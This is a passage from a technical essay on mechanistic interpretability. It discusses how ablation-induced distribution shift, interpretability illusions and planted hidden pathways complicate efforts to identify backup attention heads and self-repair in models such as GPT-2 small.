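No published study appears to have computed a PID and tested it against measured self-repair. The nearest work uses PID scores to choose heads for ablation, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did with their ranking of heads from synergistic to redundant. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar score. For each pair of heads, it measures the synergy and the redundancy that persist from one time step to the next. A head's score is its average persistent synergy across all its partners minus its average persistent redundancy.

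Neither ranking can identify a backup, because a unit is a backup for a particular primary and the averages don't show which one. Suppose one head in GPT-2 small shares a full bit with a name-mover and nothing with the other 142 heads. Its average redundancy is 1/143, or 0.007 bits, the same as that of a head that shares 0.007 bits with every other head. Both works also measure the damage from ablating the chosen heads, rather than how much those heads compensate when something else is ablated.

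A direct test could use the indirect-object task. The target would be whether the right answer is the first or second name in the sentence, which carries one bit if both are equally common. The two sources would be the direct contributions of a primary head and a candidate head to the difference between the first name's logit and the second's. These contributions are better sources than output lengths, which may be the same whichever name a head copies. If each contribution were divided into eight levels, the two sources and the target would have 128 combinations, few enough to estimate their probabilities from several thousand prompts.

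The best reason to expect such a test to find something is that mutual information does not depend on the size of a signal. An output of $0.01S$ carries the same bit as an output of $S$. A nearly silent backup could therefore have high redundancy with its primary even though ablation and attribution show almost no effect. Bystanders and erasers would score highly for the same reason, and a perfectly silent backup would still score 0.

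The choice of PID measure would matter too. Under the minimum-mutual-information rule, the redundancy between a primary and any less informative candidate is the candidate's own information about the target, so the PID would rank those candidates exactly as their individual mutual information does. The experiment would need a different measure of redundancy, with individual mutual information and plain correlation as baselines. Qin and colleagues discard heads that have little influence in the intact model, but this experiment should keep them because the backups may be among them.

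Repair should be measured on separate prompts, with different names and sentence patterns. The freezing test would measure each candidate's repair. Conditional co-ablation would also be needed to catch duplicates, and ablating each candidate alone would help expose erasers. One could test whether redundancy also predicts the amount of repair by comparing redundancy across circuits with the total self-repair that Rushing and Nanda defined.

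Restricting the comparison to the last three layers doesn't control for depth strictly enough. The comparison should rank heads within each layer separately, and a test of responsive backups should include only layers after the first primary. The experimenter should also recompute every score with random heads in place of the primaries. If the random-head scores predicted repair equally well, the PID would be detecting heads that carry information about the answer, whether or not they replace a name-mover. The test also needs several circuits, because the heads of one circuit are not independent trials and eight backups are too few to establish a difference of 0.1 in ROC-AUC.

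## How does the distribution shift caused by ablation confound the comparison?

Analysts compute mutual information from activations that the intact model produces, but an ablation makes the later layers process activations that the model may never produce on any input. When ablating a unit does damage even though another unit carries the same information, the later layers may depend on the ablated unit and not use its copy. They may also be able to use the copy but fail because the replacement value is unlike anything they normally receive. Both can happen at once, and a single measurement of the damage doesn't distinguish between them.

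### The verdict changes with the replacement value

We can check this with the four rules that fit the same recordings. Both units copy a fair bit $S$, and the table gives the percentage of inputs on which the output still equals $S$ after $X_1$ is replaced. The last column uses whichever constant, 0 or 1, gives the higher percentage.

| Rule | $X_1$ set to 0 | $X_1$ set to 1 | $X_1$ resampled | Best constant |
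|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = X_1$ | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $Y = X_2$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AND | 50 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| OR | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

As in the earlier examples, changing the replacement from 0 to 1 reverses the conclusions about AND and OR, and resampling gives 75 percent for both. The results for $Y = X_1$ and $Y = X_2$ do not change across columns, so the ablation shows which unit the output depends on in those cases, while for AND and OR it shows how the network handles a pair of values that never occurs.

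The result of mean ablation, which sets $X_1$ to 0.5, can't be predicted even from the network's output on every pair of bits. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when $X_1 + X_2$ exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both implement OR, so the two neurons agree on all four pairs of bits. But when $X_1$ is 0.5 and $X_2$ is 0, the sum exceeds 0.4 and not 0.6. Under mean ablation, the first neuron therefore always outputs 1 and is right half the time, while the second is always right.

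### Why duplicates make the shift larger

Resampling preserves how often the unit takes each value, so it seems the most natural choice. But the new value comes from an unrelated input, so it no longer matches the other units. Two perfect copies always have the same value in the intact model, but they differ on half of the inputs after one is resampled.

The size of this shift has an exact expression. In the intact model, the pair has the joint distribution $p(x_1,x_2)$, and after resampling it has the product $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is

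$$\sum_{x_1,x_2} p(x_1,x_2)\log_2\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)} = I(X_1;X_2).$$

The shift equals the mutual information between the two units, which is 0 for independent units and 1 bit for two copies of a fair bit. Resampling therefore shifts the distribution most when the units duplicate each other most closely, and it destroys the correlation that made them observationally redundant.

An experimenter can avoid the shift by drawing the new value of $X_1$ only from inputs on which $X_2$ has its current value, which keeps every pair at its normal frequency. For perfect copies, though, the new value always equals the old one, so nothing changes and all four rules score 100 percent. The rules differ only in their outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), so an intervention must produce one of those pairs to tell them apart. An ablation that stays on the normal distribution never produces either pair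 when the copies are perfect, so it is no more informative than a recording.

### How far interventions move a network

The same problem affects most ways of replacing part of an activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a disc. Suppose the activations of two units, over all inputs of some class, fill a disc of radius $r$. One input's activation lies at the right edge, $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and another's at the top, $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of the right-edge activation into the top one gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc.

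They also prove in general that patching coordinates never takes an activation outside a set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any combination of values that each occur somewhere in the set can be assembled by patching in one coordinate at a time, so if no patch ever leaves the set, the combination must belong to it. Two copies of a bit fail the condition, since each takes the values 0 and 1 but the set contains only (0,0) and (1,1).

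The theorem depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how common they are. Two units that disagree on one input in a thousand satisfy its condition, but resampling one makes them disagree on half of all inputs.

Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three methods in large language models:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation;
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features;
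- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in activation space that seem to carry a variable and swaps only the components along them between two inputs.

They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than that between two sets of natural activations. None of the three methods is an ablation, so the measurements don't show how far removing a head would shift these models' activations.

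A large shift can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing later in the network. Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless only relative to a particular claim. Here, it doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes from both units, but it does affect one about what either unit contributes.

They call a shift pernicious if it makes the network compute its answer in a way that it never does on natural inputs. One of their examples involves two duplicates. Let the network's decision be the sign of

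$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every input and therefore always cancel. With all four units at 1, $y$ is 1. Patching in a value of 3 for $h_2$ alone gives $y = -1$, so the decision flips and $h_2$ looks important. Patching 3 into $h_1$ as well restores $y = 1$. Single interventions thus make both duplicates look necessary although neither affects any natural output. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in trained networks, but it shows that damage from a single ablation can overstate a unit's role as well as understate it.

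In another example, the intervention even gives the expected answer. A small network separates two classes, and one of its hidden units outputs $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The hidden unit outputs 0 on all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The hidden unit now outputs 0.5, which alone is enough to make the network choose class A. An experimenter who expected this change would count it as a success, although the network never uses that unit to recognise class A.

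The average of the two class-A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), isn't classified as A either, because every hidden unit outputs 0. So the mean of a set of activations isn't always a valid substitute for them.

### The right answer through the wrong pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a case that is closely related to bystanders and silent units. Take a network with one input $x$ and three units:

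$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output is $x$ and comes entirely from $h_3$. The first unit carries $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it never varies but would affect the output if it did.

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output, but patching the direction that gives both units equal weight can. If $x$ is 1 in the current run and 3 in the source run, this patch raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 1 each, so the three units become 2, 1 and 1. The output is then $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as if the experimenter had patched $h_3$. This happens because the patch activates the dormant unit, $h_2$, by an amount that depends on the information in the bystander, $h_1$.

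The dormant unit $h_2$ stays at 0 when $h_3$ is removed, so it isn't a backup. A silent backup such as $X_2 = S - X_1$ responds by itself when the primary is ablated. The dormant unit is connected to $x$ only by the experimenter's choice of direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda propose checking for the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only what is left. In the example, this leaves $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect and the illusion is revealed. If patching the remaining part had nearly the same effect as the full patch, that would be evidence against an illusion.

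In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice and objected that the definition of an illusion is broad enough to include some reasonable explanations. The toy network shows only that such illusions are possible, so it can't settle the dispute. Measuring how well researchers can detect them requires a network in which the right answer is known.

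Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such networks by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit has a threshold just above the highest value its input reaches on any test prompt, so the unit outputs 0 on all of them and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes the input past the threshold, the unit fires and can alter the answer.

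They then ran 1.4 million interventions on prompts that test whether the model outputs "is" or "are", or "he" or "she". When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen tested whether several detectors could pick out these cases without information about where the pathways were. The simplest detector measures the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one. Another limits each neuron in the analysed later MLP layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones. The table gives the range of ROC-AUC across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

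| Detector | Pathway takes neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restoring each neuron's range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring typical combinations, then ranges | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations often did worse than chance, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. A small intervention can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own computation often takes a larger one. Restoring ranges worked well in the first column, but partly by construction, because it switches off planted units that are normally silent.

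The second column matters more for redundancy. In these networks, Liu and Chen spread each pathway over 128 existing neurons and kept every neuron within its usual range, so that only the combination was abnormal. No detector handled this case reliably. Resampling one of two duplicates is similar, because each unit still takes the value 0 or 1 and only the pair (0,1) is new.

Optimisation makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible types of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. DAS searches for any direction that changes the answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut this share to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

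Liu and Chen looked for such pathways in unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. Even when DAS was barred from the most obvious directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes did. This fits Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute, since the genuine signal may extend over more directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task were suspicious under a similar restriction.

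The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same criterion would miss most cases in which only the combination of activations is abnormal. On the planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed in range.

### What each remedy preserves and breaks

Since removing one copy always disturbs something, it helps to know what each method leaves intact. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the constant that does the least harm. If $L(a)$ is the model's average loss with the unit fixed at $a$, optimal ablation uses

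$$a^* = \arg\min_a L(a).$$

The best constant is 0 for the OR network and 1 for the AND network, so both score 100 percent in the last column of the first table. Optimal ablation therefore removes the disagreement between AND and OR, but $Y = X_1$ still fails.

There is a good argument for making optimal ablation the standard choice. When the replacement is independent of the current input, the average loss under resampling is an average of $L(a)$ over the values drawn, so it can't be lower than the minimum of $L(a)$. No uninformative replacement can therefore do less damage than optimal ablation. Li and Janson report that searching for circuits with optimal ablation gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods.

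Some mismatch can remain. If the output is 1 when an odd number of three copies of $S$ are 1, fixing one copy at any constant makes the other two cancel, so the output equals that constant. Accuracy is then 50 percent, although two copies of $S$ survive. Optimising the replacement is also risky. A constant can't carry information about the input, but the search might find a value that the unit never takes and that happens to push the later layers into an unusual state with low loss.

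Another approach is to preserve only the correlations that matter under a given explanation. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a network specifies which activations can be resampled without changing behaviour, and the test resamples them to see whether behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

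In causal scrubbing, if the hypothesis is that $X_1$ matters only because it carries $S$, the test draws a new $X_1$ from any input with the same $S$, so the pair stays matched and all four rules pass. If the hypothesis is that $X_1$ doesn't matter, the test draws from any input, which is ordinary resampling. The experimenter must therefore state which correlations the test will break, but the conflict between keeping a correlation and testing a copy remains.

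Freezing LayerNorm deals with a narrower problem, because it only rules out repair by rescaling. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most, or holding the scaling factors at their values from the intact model. LayerNorm normally produces vectors of one fixed length, before any learned weights are applied. But if the ablation shortens the stream while the scaling factor stays the same, the later layers receive a shorter vector than they ever do in the intact model.

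| Method | Preserves | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | The unit's average | Its variation, and sometimes its natural range |
| Resample ablation | The unit's own distribution | Its correlation with other units |
| Optimal ablation | The best performance possible with a constant | The unit's variation and its correlations |
| Causal scrubbing | Correlations that the hypothesis treats as important | Correlations that it treats as irrelevant |
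| Freezing LayerNorm, added to any of these | The intact scaling factors | The fixed length of normalised vectors |

### Is self-repair an artefact?

A silent backup is active only when something has gone wrong upstream, so it is a hidden pathway by Liu and Chen's definition. Self-repair may therefore be only a reaction to activations that the model would never produce.

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but they became more doubtful after tracing part of the repair to LayerNorm. Ablation can create combinations of activations that no input could cause, and models aren't trained to respond to these sensibly. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many other instances of self-repair may be similar by-products. They don't claim that all are, since LayerNorm's rescaling accounted for only part of the repair.

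If the backup heads in GPT-2 were an artefact of this kind, we would expect them to depend on the ablation method. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated their search for the eight documented backups with four replacement rules. The Gaussian rule uses random values with the head's usual mean and spread.

| Score (ROC-AUC) | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
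| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Changing the ablation rule shifted the single-ablation score by as much as 0.15. It shifted the conditional score, which measures how much a head's importance grows when the primary heads are ablated, by only 0.033. Zero ablation, the least natural rule in Rushing and Nanda's measurements, gave the lowest conditional score. If extreme activations had produced the backups, zero ablation should probably have given the highest.

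Freezing LayerNorm's scaling factors raised the score under zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept most of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had been making unrelated heads look slightly more like backups, so removing it made the real backups easier to distinguish.

A third control tests whether the result depends on which heads are ablated or only on how much the ablation disrupts the model. When Gong and colleagues removed equally disruptive sets of wrong heads, the score was only about 0.40. Removing other heads from the same circuit didn't reproduce the result either. The heads that stop the model from repeating the subject's name gave 0.69 and the induction heads gave 0.36, although ablating either group did more than four times as much damage as ablating the name-movers. Adding irrelevant heads to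 the correct set lowered the score gradually, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

The backups also respond before the disturbance becomes extreme. Scaling the primaries' outputs down by a quarter lengthened the backups' outputs by an average of 3.8 percent. Scaling down by half lengthened them by 7.7 percent, and removing the primaries' outputs completely lengthened them by 15 percent. The outputs of random heads changed in length by less than 1 percent throughout. Because the backups' response grew steadily from the start, it is unlikely to exist only when activations are far from their usual distribution.

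These results don't fully rule out an artefact. All four replacement rules break the correlation between the primaries and the rest of the stream, so they may share a distortion that comparing them can't reveal. The resampling rule was also less natural than its name suggests, because Gong and colleagues drew one activation per head and used it for every prompt. Finally, the scores measure how well the method ranks the backups, and that ranking could stay stable even if the amount of repair changed a lot.

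Better evidence would come from natural inputs on which the primary heads contribute little. If the backup heads contribute more on those inputs, ablation can't be the cause. Rushing and Nanda's observation that the backup heads copy names on other kinds of text suggests this may happen, though it doesn't show that they do so because the primary heads contribute little. The evidence so far suggests that the backup heads in GPT-2 probably do take over in response to a missing name, but that the measured amount of repair depends partly on the ablation. The case for repair in general is weaker, because nobody has run the same controls on most of the heads and models in which researchers have observed it.

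### A like-for-like comparison

Much of the confusion comes from comparing information measured in the intact model's activations with damage measured in the ablated model's. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the information again in the ablated model, letting the other units respond to the ablation and keeping the inputs, target and estimation method the same.

The experimenter should also measure performance with two decoders. The fixed decoder is the model's own later layers, unchanged. The retrained decoder has the same form but is retrained on the ablated activations. The table gives results for five small systems, with $X_1$ set to 0. In the last system, $X_2$ gets its value from $X_1$ instead of copying $S$ independently. Information is in bits and accuracy in percent.

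| System | $X_2$'s information about $S$, intact | After ablation | Accuracy, fixed decoder | Accuracy, retrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| $Y = X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Silent backup | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| OR, with $X_2$ copying $X_1$ | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Recordings of the intact model are misleading for the last two systems, because ablation creates a copy in one and removes an existing copy in the other. The second measurement corrects both errors. The AND network and $Y = X_1$ lose accuracy even though the information survives, because the fixed decoder doesn't use it. Setting $X_1$ to 1 restores accuracy for the AND network but not for $Y = X_1$. Because the result can depend on the replacement value, the experimenter should repeat the procedure with several values and report the spread.

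In a real network the two causes usually occur together. Let $L$ be the log-loss with the fixed decoder and $R$ the log-loss with the retrained one, and let a prime mark the value after the ablation. Then

$$L' - L = (R' - R) + \big[(L' - R') - (L - R)\big].$$

The first term estimates the information lost, and the bracket estimates the change in decoder mismatch. Suppose ablation raises the fixed decoder's loss from 0.5 to 1.5 bits and the retrained decoder's from 0.4 to 0.6. Of the 1-bit increase in the fixed decoder's loss, 0.2 bits come from lost information and 0.8 from mismatch. The retrained decoder also has to be measured on the intact model, because training may improve it even when nothing is missing. Without that measurement, the improvement would make the ablation seem less harmful than it was.

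Retraining the decoder can also mislead in transformers. The residual stream still contains the words of the prompt after a head is ablated, so a powerful decoder could learn to compute the answer from them, whether or not any other head had a copy. To test for a copy in particular heads, the experimenter should give the retrained decoder only those heads' outputs at the final position, and keep it too simple to work out the answer from anything else.
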